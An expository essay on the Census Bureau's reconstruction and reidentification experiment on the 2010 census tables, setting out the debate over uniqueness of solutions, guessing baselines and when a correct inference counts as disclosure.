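In 2014 Dwork and Aaron Roth named the general lesson the fundamental law of information recovery. A publisher that answers too many questions too accurately will destroy the privacy of its data. In *Why Statistical Agencies Need to Take Privacy-loss Budgets Seriously* (2016), John Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, equated this law with Dinur and Nissim's result, which he called the database reconstruction theorem. He wrote that publishing too many statistics too accurately exposes the entire database "with certainty".

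The following year he told statistical agencies that this was "the death knell for public-use detailed tabulations and microdata sets" in their traditional form (quoted in Ruggles, 2018, *Implications of Differential Privacy for Census Bureau Data and Research*). Abowd's 2018 conference talk, *Staring-Down the Database Reconstruction Theorem*, used the same phrase for the theorem itself, but weakened the claim about exposure to "with near certainty".

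The theorem shows that publishing enough accurate statistics about a database exposes it. The Bureau had published billions of statistics from the 2010 census, most of them accurate, and its traditional methods set no limit on how much they could reveal together. Abowd therefore proposed differential privacy, which adds noise to the statistics and tracks the total exposure so that the Bureau could limit it.

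The argument is strongest on the need for agencies to track everything they have released. *How Will Statistical Agencies Operate When All Data Are Private?* (Abowd, 2017) describes researchers who ask how their six regression coefficients could possibly compromise anyone. The six coefficients may be harmless alone, but the theorems show that statistics can together expose a database even when each is slightly wrong. An agency that assesses only its latest publication misses this cumulative risk. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues' work supports the example, since each coefficient can supply another equation about the secret values.

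The argument is weaker when applied to the actual census tables. In the 2017 lecture's version of the theorem, a finite series of queries can reconstruct any finite database to any accuracy. If the publisher answers exactly, this is trivially true, because the attacker can ask about one person at a time. But the danger of a given publication depends on which queries the publisher answers, and the lecture's version leaves that out.

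Dinur and Nissim's attacker also knows in advance which person each bit belongs to, so recovering a bit reveals a fact about a named person, but the Bureau's attacker must still attach names to the census records after reconstructing them. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) therefore gives separate success rates for reconstructing records and for attaching names to them.

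The theorems also don't show that adding noise is the only remedy, since an agency could instead publish fewer or less detailed tables. The 2017 lecture concludes that formally private methods, of which differential privacy is the leading example, are the only methods left. That conclusion depends on assumptions beyond the theorems about how much detail users need and what attackers may learn from other sources.

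### Why each set of tables needs its own check

The critics' main reply is that a database may not have a unique reconstruction. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, accepts that Dinur and Nissim's framework is valuable but points out that it does not mean every database has one.

A publisher can release an enormous number of exact statistics without revealing any individual's data. Suppose 100 people are divided into 50 pairs, and exactly one member of each pair has the disease. The publisher releases the exact count for every pair, which is always 1. Each pair leaves two possibilities, so 2⁵⁰ databases fit the counts, more than a quadrillion. The publisher could also release the exact total for every possible combination of pairs, which is more than a quadrillion statistics, and still not reveal who is ill in any pair, because swapping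 the disease statuses of a pair's two members would change none of the totals.

Now suppose that in each pair either both people are ill or neither is. The count for each pair is then 2 or 0, and the same 50 statistics reveal all 100 bits. Only the data changed, so you have to examine the published numbers to tell whether a release has only one solution. Counting the statistics or reading the list of tables isn't enough.

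*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) excludes some of this redundancy by stating the theorem for many linearly independent statistics, meaning that none can be calculated from the others by adding, subtracting and scaling. This rules out the quadrillion totals, but the 50 pair counts are linearly independent and still leave the bits undetermined. Linear algebra alone would need 100 independent exact counts to guarantee a unique answer for 100 people.

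Census tables fall well short of that standard. According to Abowd's 2018 talk, a person's sex, age, race and ethnicity can form 28,980 combinations, and a reconstruction must work out how many residents of a block have each one. A block's tables contain far fewer counts than that. Reconstruction is possible because the numbers of residents can't be negative or fractional, which is why zeros reveal so much. Abowd says in the talk that whether the solution is unique depends on how sparse the tables are. A block with many zeros may have only one solution, while a block whose residents are spread over many cells may have a great number.

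In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022), Muralidhar's central objection to the Bureau's attack on its own 2010 tables is that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and each leads to different names for the records. He considers the Bureau's identifications easy to refute unless it can prove that the solution is unique or that most solutions lead to the same names. In *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), Census Bureau authors reply that he used the wrong schema and an unrepresentative block. They also argue that if other solutions were an obstacle to identifying people, they would already have lowered the measured success rate.

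That reply reasonably defends the measured rate, but an attacker, who can't see the confidential file, still needs to know which reconstructed records to trust. That depends on how far the possible solutions can differ. The Bureau's researchers use the term solution variability for the largest share of records that can differ between two reconstructions that both fit the published tables. If it is zero, only one reconstruction fits. An attacker can look for its value in each block by using a solver to search for the two fitting datasets that differ most. Abowd and colleagues, in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, eventually measured uniqueness for the 2010 tables and found that at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the confidential ones.

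## The reconstruction of the 2010 Census

In an attack on its own 2010 tables, the Census Bureau rebuilt a record for everyone counted. It then checked these records against its confidential files, which an outsider could not do. In the final account of the experiment, Abowd and colleagues report that in 70% of inhabited blocks, only one set of records fits the tables when ages are grouped as they are in the block tables.

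### Thirty-four sets of tables

The Bureau published 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census, with more than 150 billion statistics. The researchers used 34 sets, which hold about 5 billion statistics for inhabited areas, leaving out any that a reader could calculate from the others. Eighteen of the sets cover blocks. They count residents by race, by ethnicity, and by sex and age, and repeat the sex-and-age count for nine racial and ethnic groups. The other sixteen cover census tracts and give age in single years.

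The researchers wanted five facts about each person: block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. With ages in 38 groups, a resident of a given block can fit any of 2 × 38 × 63 × 2, or 9,576, descriptions. Let x stand for the list of how many residents fit each description. Every published count is the sum of some of these numbers, so the tables amount to a set of equations,

Ax = c,

where c is the list of published counts and A records which descriptions each count includes. The numbers in x must be whole and can't be negative. Problems of this kind are called integer programs, and the researchers solved them with a commercial program, Gurobi.

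There are many more descriptions than equations, but the zeros in the tables immediately eliminate most of the descriptions. The online appendix to *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* explains that the Bureau's traditional methods did nothing to hide these zeros.

The researchers made two reconstructions. One used only the block tables and solved each block separately. The other added the tract tables and solved all the blocks in a tract together, because the blocks' residents have to add up to the tract's counts. The researchers did not set the solver to favor likely records, so when several solutions fit the tables, it returned whichever one it found.

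### What two tables settle

Two block tables determine the sex and age group on every record. P12 counts males and females in 23 age groups, and P14 counts males and females under 20 by single year of age. Together they give the number of males and females in each of the 38 groups. For example, a count of three women aged 25 to 29 becomes three records that read "female, 25 to 29". Every possible reconstruction of the block therefore contains the same list of sexes and age groups. The solver only has to assign a race and an ethnicity to each record and, for people over 21, choose a year within the age group.

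In a block with one resident, the tables also determine race and ethnicity. Suppose P12 shows one man aged 40 to 44, the race table shows one Asian person, and the table of Hispanic residents is empty. The block's only record is then for a non-Hispanic Asian man aged 40 to 44.

Reconstructing larger blocks often takes only a little subtraction. *Escalation of Commitment* (Muralidhar and Ruggles 2024) uses the example of the 50 women aged 22 to 24 on a Manhattan block. The tables show that 44 are white, 5 are Asian and 1 is of some other race. Another table counts 43 non-Hispanic white women of that age, so the remaining white woman is Hispanic. The block has 80 Asian residents of all ages and 80 non-Hispanic Asian residents, so none of the five Asian women is Hispanic. The tables also count two Hispanic women aged 22 to 24. One is the white woman already found, so the other must be the woman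 of some other race, which completes all 50 records.

Subtraction fails when two people could exchange a characteristic without changing any count. Imagine a block of 20 people, 16 of them white and not Hispanic. The other four are a Black woman and an Asian woman, both aged 30 to 34, and a Black man and an Asian man, both aged 40 to 44. The tables show that one of the two women is Hispanic and so is one of the two men, and that the block has one Hispanic Black resident and one Hispanic Asian resident. Two solutions fit:

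| Resident | One solution | The other solution |
|---|---|---|
| Black woman, 30 to 34 | Hispanic | Not Hispanic |
| Asian woman, 30 to 34 | Not Hispanic | Hispanic |
| Black man, 40 to 44 | Not Hispanic | Hispanic |
| Asian man, 40 to 44 | Hispanic | Not Hispanic |

The block tables can't distinguish these two solutions, but the tract tables might. If the tract tables show no Hispanic Asian women aged 30 to 34, only the left-hand solution is possible.

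### How far two solutions can differ

To calculate a block's solution variability, Abowd and colleagues find one solution and then run a second integer program that looks for the solution least like it. They use only published data, so an attacker could do the same. The result is a percentage:

solution variability = 100 × D / 2N,

where N is the number of residents. To get D, they take the difference between the two solutions in the number of people who fit each description, and add up these differences over all descriptions. Dividing by 2N is necessary because changing one record alters two numbers: one description loses a person and another gains one. In the imaginary block, four records change, so D is 8 and the solution variability is 100 × 8/40, or 20%. At most a fifth of the block's records can be wrong, and even those are wrong only about ethnicity.

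If the solution variability is zero, the attacker has proved that the reconstructed records are the ones the Bureau used to make the tables. The researchers calculated it for all 6,207,027 inhabited blocks and found that it was zero in about 70% of them. They reported that 97 million people, nearly a third of the country, lived in these blocks. Their breakdown by block size adds up to 88.6 million people in 69.4% of the blocks. The higher figure comes from a table that goes up in steps of 5% of blocks, and its last step evidently includes some blocks where a few records could differ.

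Nationally, no two solutions can differ in more than 20.1% of records. The solver measures distance from the solution it finds first, and two other solutions could be twice as far from each other as they are from that one. The researchers therefore doubled their result, an average of about 10%, to get a limit that holds for any attacker's solution. The true figure is probably well below this limit. To save computing time, they required only that a block's residents not exceed the tract's counts, which allowed some solutions that the full tract tables would exclude.

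Adding tables can only reduce the uncertainty. An earlier version of the experiment left out two of the 34 sets of tables, both of which count people by detailed race, one for all residents and one for adults. Without them, the researchers found a single solution in 65% of blocks, which held 82.9 million people. Adding the two sets let an attacker be sure of the records of about 14 million more people, although that gain is only approximate if the researchers counted both totals in steps of 5%. The final experiment used only 18 of the 177 sets of population tables for blocks, so an attacker who used more of them could presumably resolve more blocks.

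### Comparison with the confidential files

A unique solution is an exact copy of the swapped file, since the Bureau computed the tables from that file. Only the Bureau could check how well it matches what people told the census. The researchers took the reconstruction based on both block and tract tables and compared it to the swapped file and to the original answers in the Census Edited File. They matched records one to one, so that one real person's record could not count as a match for two reconstructed records.

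With grouped ages, 95.2% of the reconstructed records matched the swapped file and 91.9% matched the original answers. With exact ages, 48.5% and 46.6% matched. The exact-age rates are lower because the Bureau published single years of age for people over 21 only in the tract tables. A tract table may show that seven Black men in the tract are 26, but not which blocks they live on, so the solver distributes the ages among the blocks arbitrarily. The assigned age is usually wrong but always falls within the right age group. For people 21 and under, each age group is a single year, so this problem does not arise.

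The results vary a great deal with the size of the block. All the matches in this table use grouped ages:

| Residents on block | People (millions) | People in blocks with one solution | Reconstruction matches swapped file | Swapped file matches original answers | Reconstruction matches original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 8.1 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 10–49 | 67.6 | 71.6% | 98.8% | 94.1% | 93.0% |
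| 50–99 | 69.1 | 31.1% | 96.4% | 96.5% | 93.1% |
| 100–249 | 80.0 | 11.4% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| 250–499 | 42.9 | 2.7% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| 500–999 | 27.0 | 0.7% | 91.6% | 98.9% | 90.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 14.0 | 1.2% | 92.1% | 99.3% | 91.7% |

In the smallest blocks, the reconstruction recovers the records behind the published tables almost perfectly, but about a quarter of those records do not match the original answers because the Bureau deliberately concentrated its swapping there. In the largest blocks, the Bureau altered almost nothing, so nearly all the error comes from the reconstruction. The match in those blocks is still above 90%, even though hardly any have a unique solution. A block can have several solutions that differ in only a few records, and the solver's arbitrary choice among them then adds little error.

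These percentages measure how accurately the experiment rebuilt the file, not how much an attacker learned about anyone, because guessing can also match many records.

The result shows that the Bureau's 2010 rules were contradictory, because they were far stricter for individual records than for tables. For blocks with a unique solution, the 34 sets of tables are equivalent to a file of individual records that gives each person's block, so aggregation gave no protection there at the level of grouped ages. In 2022 the Bureau approved the release of the reconstructed records. The researchers have since published a sample from 29 tracts and the programs and data needed to rebuild the rest.

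### The objection that countless reconstructions fit

Muralidhar's case that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables comes from a single tract in Laramie County, Wyoming. He looked at the 338 men there aged 25 to 29, who live on 87 blocks. Thirteen of them are Black and not Hispanic, and the tract tables show that one of the thirteen is 25, seven are 26, two are 27, two are 28 and one is 29. Nothing in the tables shows which man is which age. The number of ways to hand out the ages is

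13 × 792 × 10 × 3 × 1 = 308,880,

where 13 is the number of men who could be the 25-year-old, 792 is the number of ways to choose seven men aged 26 from the remaining twelve, and so on. Some of these assignments are the same list in a different order, since six of the men share a block with another of the thirteen, but thousands of different ones remain. For the 263 non-Hispanic white men, the possibilities for the 25-year-olds alone exceed 10⁴⁶.

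He then made ten reconstructions and matched each with an invented list of the residents' identities. Following an early version of the Bureau's attack, he looked first for an exact age match and then for an age one year off. On average, two reconstructions gave the same identity to only 16% of the records, and no record received the same identity all ten times. He concluded that an agency could refute any attacker's claim by producing another reconstruction that fits equally well.

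Muralidhar's arithmetic is right, but his solutions differ only in single years of age. One of his blocks has ten men in this age group: four non-Hispanic white, four non-Hispanic Black, one Hispanic white and one Hispanic American Indian. That list is the same in all ten reconstructions. Muralidhar himself writes that once the block records are listed, only year of age is missing. If ages are grouped as they are in the block tables, his countless solutions for these men become one.

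*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* centres the Bureau's reply on this point. If a block has zero solution variability with grouped ages, then every solution with single years of age has the same sexes, races and ethnicities, and can differ only in where people fall within their age groups. Those groups are two to five years wide for adults from 22 to 84, and the last group covers everyone aged 85 and over. The Bureau also points out that Muralidhar overlooked the table that gives single years of age for children on each block, and that he used seven race categories where the tables have 63.

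An attacker can find someone who is the only man or woman in an age group on the block without knowing their exact age. In Muralidhar's own tract, 26 of the 87 blocks have just one man aged 25 to 29. The ten reconstructions give such a man different ages, and Muralidhar finds no match when the age is off by more than a year. But anyone who knows that one man in his late twenties lives on the block can find his record and read his race and ethnicity. The objection is stronger for the block with ten such men, because the attacker can't tell them apart by sex and age group and has to guess which record belongs to whom.

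Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023) argue more broadly that an agency can prevent reconstruction by using traditional methods properly, and that the size of the areas for which it releases exact counts matters even more than the method. They may be right, but their argument concerns tables the Bureau could have published instead. As *An In-Depth Examination* points out, the Bureau did not suppress anything in the 2010 file that the attack used, and it released exact counts from the swapped file down to single blocks.

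By 2024 the critics' position had changed considerably. Muralidhar and Ruggles report that simple arithmetic, like the subtraction for the Manhattan block, reconstructs every resident in 5,462,028 of the 6,207,027 inhabited blocks, or 88%. Their share is higher than the Bureau's 70% partly because they use only seven categories of race. They regard the reconstruction as looking up figures in tables, and they find it hard to believe that the Bureau did not know this when it published the tables.

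The claims that reconstruction is this easy and that it yields nothing definite are hard to reconcile unless the second applies only to exact ages. Muralidhar and Ruggles do limit it to exact ages, and they suggest that the Bureau turned to grouped ages because its attempt at single years had done little better than chance. The newer argument weakens the Bureau's explanation that it changed its method because advances in computing had made an old protection unsafe. If a patient reader could have reconstructed most blocks by hand in 2011, those advances had little to do with it. But this would also suggest that aggregation gives even weaker protection than Abowd and colleagues claim.

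Researchers also disagree about how far the attack would extend to other characteristics. Abowd and colleagues say it would be straightforward to add each person's relationship to the householder, and they list the tables an attacker would use. Muralidhar and Ruggles reply that writing down the equations does not guarantee a unique solution, and that no block table crosses relationship with sex, age and race as the tables for the other variables do. The Bureau has not published results for this larger reconstruction. An experiment by Liu and colleagues on synthetic household records partly supports the critics, because none of its 500 blocks had a unique solution, but the tables still exposed many individual households. The finding of near-complete reconstruction should therefore be limited to the five variables tested.

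### What swapping still protected

The critics also object that an attacker can recover only the swapped file, never the original answers. Abowd and colleagues agree, and made no attempt to undo the swaps. They report that every household had some chance of being swapped unless the Bureau had estimated its entire record. The chance was higher for households on blocks with few people and for those with a member whose race was unique on the block. The Bureau paired each chosen household with another that had the same number of people and the same number of adults, then exchanged their locations. Each block's total population and number of adults therefore stayed the same.

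So the people who were easiest to identify were also the most likely to have had their household swapped with another. On a block with fewer than ten residents, an attacker who treats a reconstructed record as a true census response will be wrong about a quarter of the time, even with proof that the record is in the swapped file. That proof doesn't show whether the record was swapped, and the Bureau has never revealed which records it swapped.

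Across the whole population, though, 96.4% of the records in the swapped file match an original answer from the same block, so swapping leaves most people as exposed as they would be without it. Outside information can weaken swapping further. If a commercial list shows a couple in their seventies at an address and the reconstructed block has nobody over 50, the attacker can suspect a swap. The Bureau may have moved the couple's records to a nearby block where a couple of that age appears unexpectedly.

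## When a correct inference about a person counts as a disclosure

The reconstructed records have no names, so the Census Bureau's researchers matched them to files that list people by name. Some of the resulting inferences were correct, and most of the argument over the experiment has been about which of these were disclosures.

### Adding names

The attacker needs an outside file with names, addresses, sexes and ages. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, suggest that the attacker might be a neighbour, a landlord, a data company or a foreign agent. An address shows which block a person lives on, so the attacker can match the file to the reconstructed records by block, sex and age. Suppose the file lists Ruth Hall, aged 68, and the reconstruction has only one woman aged 67 to 69 on her block, who is Black and not Hispanic.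 The attacker concludes that Ruth Hall is Black and not Hispanic.

Abowd and colleagues automated this step. Within each block, their program first paired records with the same sex and exact age, then paired the leftovers by sex and age group. It used each record only once. Each pair is a putative match, meaning that the attacker believes the record belongs to the named person. The match is confirmed if the original census answers show the same person on that block, with the same sex, age or age group, race and ethnicity. Precision is the share of putative matches that are confirmed:

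precision = 100 × confirmed matches / putative matches.

The first version of the attack used files the Bureau had bought from commercial vendors. *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) reports that the Bureau found putative matches for 45% of the population. It confirmed 38% of those matches, covering about 17% of the population, or some 52 million people. The other 62% were wrong.

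In the final version, the researchers ran the attack with two outside files. One was commercial, and the other represented what an attacker with excellent information would know. For the second file, the researchers took the block, sex and age of 276 million people from the original census answers, replaced each name with a code, and left out race and ethnicity.

| Outside file | Records (millions) | Putative matches (millions) | Confirmed matches (millions) | Precision |
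|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 286.7 | 166.1 | 68.5 | 41.2% |
| Taken from the census | 276.0 | 267.8 | 208.5 | 77.9% |

Much of the error in the first row comes from the commercial file. Only 37.1% of its usable records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. If a vendor listed someone at an old address, even a perfect reconstruction could not have produced a confirmed match. Abowd and colleagues add that commercial data had become much more accurate by about 2020, so a later attacker could probably achieve a precision higher than 41.2%.

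### The argument that guessing does as well

The critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some matches will be correct by chance, or because neighbours tend to be alike. A count of correct matches is therefore evidence of disclosure only if it is higher than a guesser's count.
2. A guesser would have got about as many right as the Bureau's attack did.
3. So the attack does not show that the 2010 tables disclosed anyone's answers.

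Both sides accept some version of the first premise. Ruggles and Van Riper support the second with a simulation. They filled 10,000 imaginary blocks with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the national distribution. They then drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex, looked for each one in every block, and found a match 52.6% of the time. For race and ethnicity, they assumed that the guesser assigns everyone the most common combination on the block, which is right for 77.8% of people. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%. The Bureau's early results were not much better, with 46.48% of the reconstructed records matching a real person on all the characteristics.

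The simulation overstates how often random guesses are correct, because it counts a success whenever anyone on the block fits. If a block has one 40-year-old man, ten random records for 40-year-old men would all count as correct, although nine of them describe nobody. Abowd and colleagues call such match rates spurious, and their own program prevents the problem by matching each record only once.

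Generous matching matters most in large blocks, where almost any combination of age and sex is likely to turn up. On a block of about 250 people, the random guess fits someone 75.8% of the time. On blocks with fewer than ten people, it fits someone only 2.6% of the time, while the Bureau's early attack was right for just over 20% of records, even though it also had to match race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the 20% to guessing the exact year within a five-year age group, which succeeds about one time in five. But such a guess helps only if the attacker already has the right age group, sex, race and ethnicity from the tables, and they accept that the tables supply these almost perfectly.

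Ruggles and Van Riper have better evidence in an experiment that the Bureau reported in 2021. The Bureau's researchers swapped half of all households with households on other blocks, far more than in any real census, and repeated the attack. The match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. The Bureau concluded that even extreme swapping does not protect people. Ruggles and Van Riper conclude that most of the matches must be due to chance, because the match rate hardly changed. They seem to be right about the overall match rate.

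In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Paul Francis uses real census tables to test a simpler method than the Census Bureau's attack. He guesses that a person has the most common combination of race and ethnicity on their block, which requires knowing only their address. This guess averages 75% precision for 98% of people. The version of the Bureau's attack that he examined also averaged 75%, but for only 85% of people, and it required knowing everyone's age and sex as well. For 11% of people, the simpler guess is practically certain to be right, because everyone on their block has the same race and ethnicity.

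Francis used a special release of the 2010 tables with noise added by the Bureau's new method for 2020. If guessing someone's race from the most common race on their block is a breach of confidentiality, the new method does not prevent it. If it is not a breach, the Bureau should not count the same inference as a breach in its own attack. Francis thinks it is not a breach, since the Bureau's own handbook gives the example of guessing that a Montana resident is white because 89.4% of Montanans are. He grants that a real threat may exist, but asks the Bureau for cases in which matching reveals substantially more than the statistics are meant to reveal.

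The Bureau's final results support the second premise for the population as a whole. Abowd and colleagues reran the matching with several other sources of race and ethnicity in place of the reconstruction. Two of these were statistical baselines, which measure how well someone can infer a person's answer from the neighbours' answers. One always guesses the most common combination of race and ethnicity on the block. The other guesses at random in proportion to the block's totals, so on a block where 70% of people are non-Hispanic white, it guesses that combination 70% of the time.

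| Source of race and ethnicity | Precision, commercial file | Precision, file taken from the census |
|---|---|---|
| Original census answers | 49.4% | 86.1% |
| Swapped file | 48.5% | 85.3% |
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Commonest combination on the block | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Random guess in proportion | 39.9% | 66.3% |

With commercial data, guessing the commonest combination beats the reconstruction by almost five percentage points. With the better file, it does only slightly worse.

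Muralidhar and Ruggles use an imaginary block with ten women aged 22 to 24, all white and not Hispanic, to explain how such matches arise. The Bureau's program can't tell the ten records apart, so it gives each one a name arbitrarily. Every match is then confirmed, because all ten women live there and have the same race and ethnicity. Muralidhar and Ruggles call the confirmation circular, since the code that establishes each woman's identity came from the outside file. It is only partly circular, because the race and ethnicity came from the tables and could have been wrong. But they are right that we learn very little from ten confirmed matches on this block, and that the national totals include a great many matches like these.

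The top row of the table counts against the critics' conclusion. An attacker with the commercial file and a copy of the original census answers, without names, would reach a precision of 49.4%, only 3.5 points better than the guess, but nobody would conclude that the Bureau could have published those answers for every block. The national average hides disclosures because most people are like their neighbours, and for them a guess works about as well as their own record. So the critics' first two premises can be true of the average while the census tables still expose people about whom the guess is wrong.

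### Leaving one person out

The Bureau's researchers accept that guessing does as well nationally, but argue that the national average is the wrong comparison. To decide whether the tables disclosed a person's answer, they ask what an attacker could have inferred about that person if the Bureau had compiled the same tables without their record. If the inference would have been just as good, it can't have depended on the person's own answer, so the researchers don't count it as a disclosure.

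For example, Lincoln County, West Virginia, had 20,463 residents in 2020, and 96.7% of them reported white as their only race. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can be 96.7% confident that she is white, whether or not she returned her form. The inference reveals a fact about the county, not any answer she gave.

This test differs from the one the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed in 1977, under which a disclosure occurs whenever published statistics let someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could without the statistics. By that definition, the figure for Lincoln County discloses Jane Doe's race to anyone who did not know what the county was like. Abowd and Hawes argue that the older definition would forbid nearly everything statistics are for. For example, a study published in 1954 linked smoking to deaths from lung cancer, and insurers can now use that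 link to charge a smoker born in 1990 more. This may harm the smoker, but the study can't have disclosed their medical record, because they were not alive when it took place. American law also distinguishes between describing groups and identifying the people in them.

The test therefore doesn't depend on whether an inference is harmful. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that this can seem counterintuitive. A statistic can hurt people without depending on any one person's record, for instance by showing which neighbourhoods have many same-sex couples. They treat whether to publish such a statistic as a policy question, separate from confidentiality.

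They illustrate the test with a block of ten non-Hispanic people, nine white and one Asian. If the target is white, leaving out that person's record leaves eight white people and one Asian person. Someone who guesses the most common race is still right, and someone who guesses each race in proportion to its share of the remaining records is right eight times out of nine. If the target is the Asian resident, the other nine are all white, so both guessers say "white" and are wrong. Over all ten residents, the first guesser is right 90% of the time and the second 80%. (The paper gives 81.1% for the second, but its own rule works out to 80%.)

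Suppose that the Asian resident is also the block's only woman aged 30 to 34. The attacker, who knows her name, address and age, finds the one reconstructed record that fits and learns her race from it. Without her record, the block would have no woman in that age group and the attacker would find nothing. The attack succeeds only because she answered the census, or because someone answered for her. The same attack would also correctly infer a white neighbour's race, but the other residents' records would have revealed that anyway.

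This also answers the puzzle about the ten young women. If the Bureau removed one of their records, the remaining nine would still show that women of that age on the block are white and not Hispanic. All ten matches are correct, but none is a disclosure by this test. (Differential privacy turns the idea of leaving one record out into a mathematical guarantee.)

### People unlike their neighbours

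To apply the test exactly, the Bureau would have to remove one person, swap and tabulate the whole census again, repeat the attack, and then do the same for everyone else. The researchers instead looked for people whose own records must have made the difference. They chose people who met three conditions:

- The person's race and ethnicity are not the commonest combination on the block.
- Nobody else on the block has the same sex and age group.
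- Only one set of records fits the block's tables, so the reconstruction is exact.

For this group, the attack using the file taken from the census had a precision of 95.2%. Guessing in proportion to how common each combination was had a precision of about 20%, and guessing the most common combination was right only 2.5% to 3.3% of the time. That last figure should be close to zero, since the group excludes everyone with the most common combination. It is presumably higher because swapping or a tie changed which combination counted as the most common in some blocks.

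Even the 20% overstates how well guessing works, so the attack's real advantage is larger than the comparison suggests. The researchers let both guessers use the block's full totals, which include the target's own answer. On the block of ten, the proportional guesser would therefore guess "Asian" one time in ten, but without the woman's record it would never guess "Asian". On a block of five, one unusual resident makes up a fifth of the total.

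The size of the group is easy to misread. The paper's abstract speaks of correctly inferring race and ethnicity "for 3.4 million vulnerable population uniques" with 95% accuracy, which sounds like 3.2 million correct inferences. There were fewer:

| | People |
|---|---|
| In the group | 3,364,000 |
| Matched to a reconstructed record | 2,418,000 |
| Matched, with the correct race and ethnicity | 2,301,000 |

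The attacker was right about 95.2% of the matched people. Those correctly inferred people make up 68% of the whole group and about 0.7% of the country's population.

The other 946,000 people went unmatched largely because of swapping. The outside file in this run had the right block, sex and age for everyone, and the reconstruction exactly copies the sexes and age groups in the swapped file. A match could therefore fail only if the swapped file had nobody of that sex and age group on the block, as happens when the Bureau moves the household's record elsewhere. Swapping hid more than a quarter of the group from this attack, but it did little to protect people whose records stayed in place.

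Abowd and colleagues give one case that comes close to what Francis asked for. In 2010, only one Montana resident reported a particular combination of four races, and that person lived on a block of 15 people where only one set of records fits the tables. Someone guessing from Montana's totals would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of naming that combination, and no chance if the person had not been counted. The paper puts the attacker's precision at 95.2%. That figure is an average for the whole group, and the Bureau was more likely to swap households in which someone's race was unique on the block, so the chance in this case may be lower. Even so, the record is in the tables, and no one could have inferred it from general facts about Montana.

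The result does not depend entirely on exactly reconstructed blocks. Abowd and Hawes, using a slightly earlier version of the attack, give figures for people in all blocks who are unique in sex and age group. For those unlike their neighbours, precision was 89.2% with commercial data and 81.5% with the file taken from the census. However, the attack found a match for only 13.7% of them with commercial data, compared with 86.2% with the census file.

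An attacker's chance of being right is somewhat lower than these figures, because the researchers sorted people by their true answers, which the attacker doesn't have. The attacker sees a reconstructed record with an unusual race and has to decide whether to believe it, and some of these records will have been attached to people whose race matches their neighbours'.

Abowd and Hawes' percentages allow a rough estimate of how often the attack, using the better outside file, is right when it gives someone a race or ethnicity that is unusual for the block. Of every 100 people who are unique in sex and age group, about 80 have the block's most common race and ethnicity and 20 do not. The attack is right about 14 of the 20 and wrong about 3, and it wrongly gives an unusual race or ethnicity to about 3 of the 80. An attacker who looks only at the unusual results would therefore see 14 correct ones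 and 3 to 6 false ones, a success rate of roughly 70% to 83%. The rate should be higher in exactly reconstructed blocks, because swapping is almost the only source of error there. Even 70% is far above what guessing achieves for people whose race or ethnicity is unusual for their block.

The number of people exposed in this way depends on who counts as unique. Muralidhar and Ruggles say that only 17.4% of the population is unique on a block in sex and age group, and that no one could claim to have identified more. Abowd and colleagues' breakdown by block size adds up to about 23%, perhaps because they use finer age groups. Either way, most of the people counted in the 97% putative match rate with the better file are people the attacker could not tell apart from a neighbour. The Bureau's national totals are therefore a poor measure of disclosure, and the real evidence comes from the much smaller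 group of unusual people.

### What remains in dispute

The critics doubt that correct inferences about race and ethnicity matter if those facts are not sensitive. Ruggles and Van Riper note that the census asks for a few basic characteristics that people can often find in voter registrations or property records. Abowd and colleagues reply that commercial files often lack race and ethnicity or get them wrong, and that legal restrictions keep many children out of those files. They also list more sensitive facts that the census collects, such as whether a couple is same-sex, whether a child is adopted, and whether more people live in a rented home than the lease allows.

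Those examples are more troubling than race, but the experiment did not test them. It did not reconstruct household relationships, and researchers disagree about how well an attacker could. On the evidence so far, the tables exposed the race and ethnicity of some people who differ from their neighbours. The harm varies greatly with who learns this, since a neighbour or landlord will usually know a resident's race already, while a distant company with a list of names may not. The Census Act protects whatever a respondent reported, even if it is harmless, so the Bureau must protect race however sensitive it is. The sensitivity affects only how much accuracy the Bureau should give up to do so.

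Ruggles and Van Riper raise a more practical objection, that an intruder would have no way to check any particular inference. In blocks with only one possible reconstruction at the level of age groups, Muralidhar's objection that others fit equally well no longer applies, but swapping still leaves some doubt about each record. Abowd and colleagues suggest that an attacker could estimate the error rate with a small survey of people whose race is known. The attacker could also find the national rate in their paper. Knowing the rate would not show which matches are wrong, but someone compiling a marketing list or a voter file seldom needs certainty about each name.

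Ruggles and Van Riper also thought it implausible that anyone would spend the time and money to reconstruct census records, but Ruggles' later work with Muralidhar finds that simple arithmetic is enough for most blocks. Some people also have ordinary reasons to try. Abowd and colleagues note that the experts who draw electoral districts, and the demographers who work for school districts, keep files of names and addresses and routinely improve them with census tables. They could end up with a person's confidential answer without intending any harm.

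Muralidhar and Ruggles wrote in 2024 that nobody had documented a case of someone identifying a real person from published census tables. Abowd and colleagues answer that malicious users do not advertise what they do. A company that used the tables to add race to its customer list would leave no trace for the Bureau to find, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has done it. Still, the Bureau can't point to anyone harmed by the 2010 tables. It argues instead from its legal duty not to publish identifiable answers and from an experiment in which its own staff acted as the attacker.

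## Differential privacy and its use in the 2020 Census

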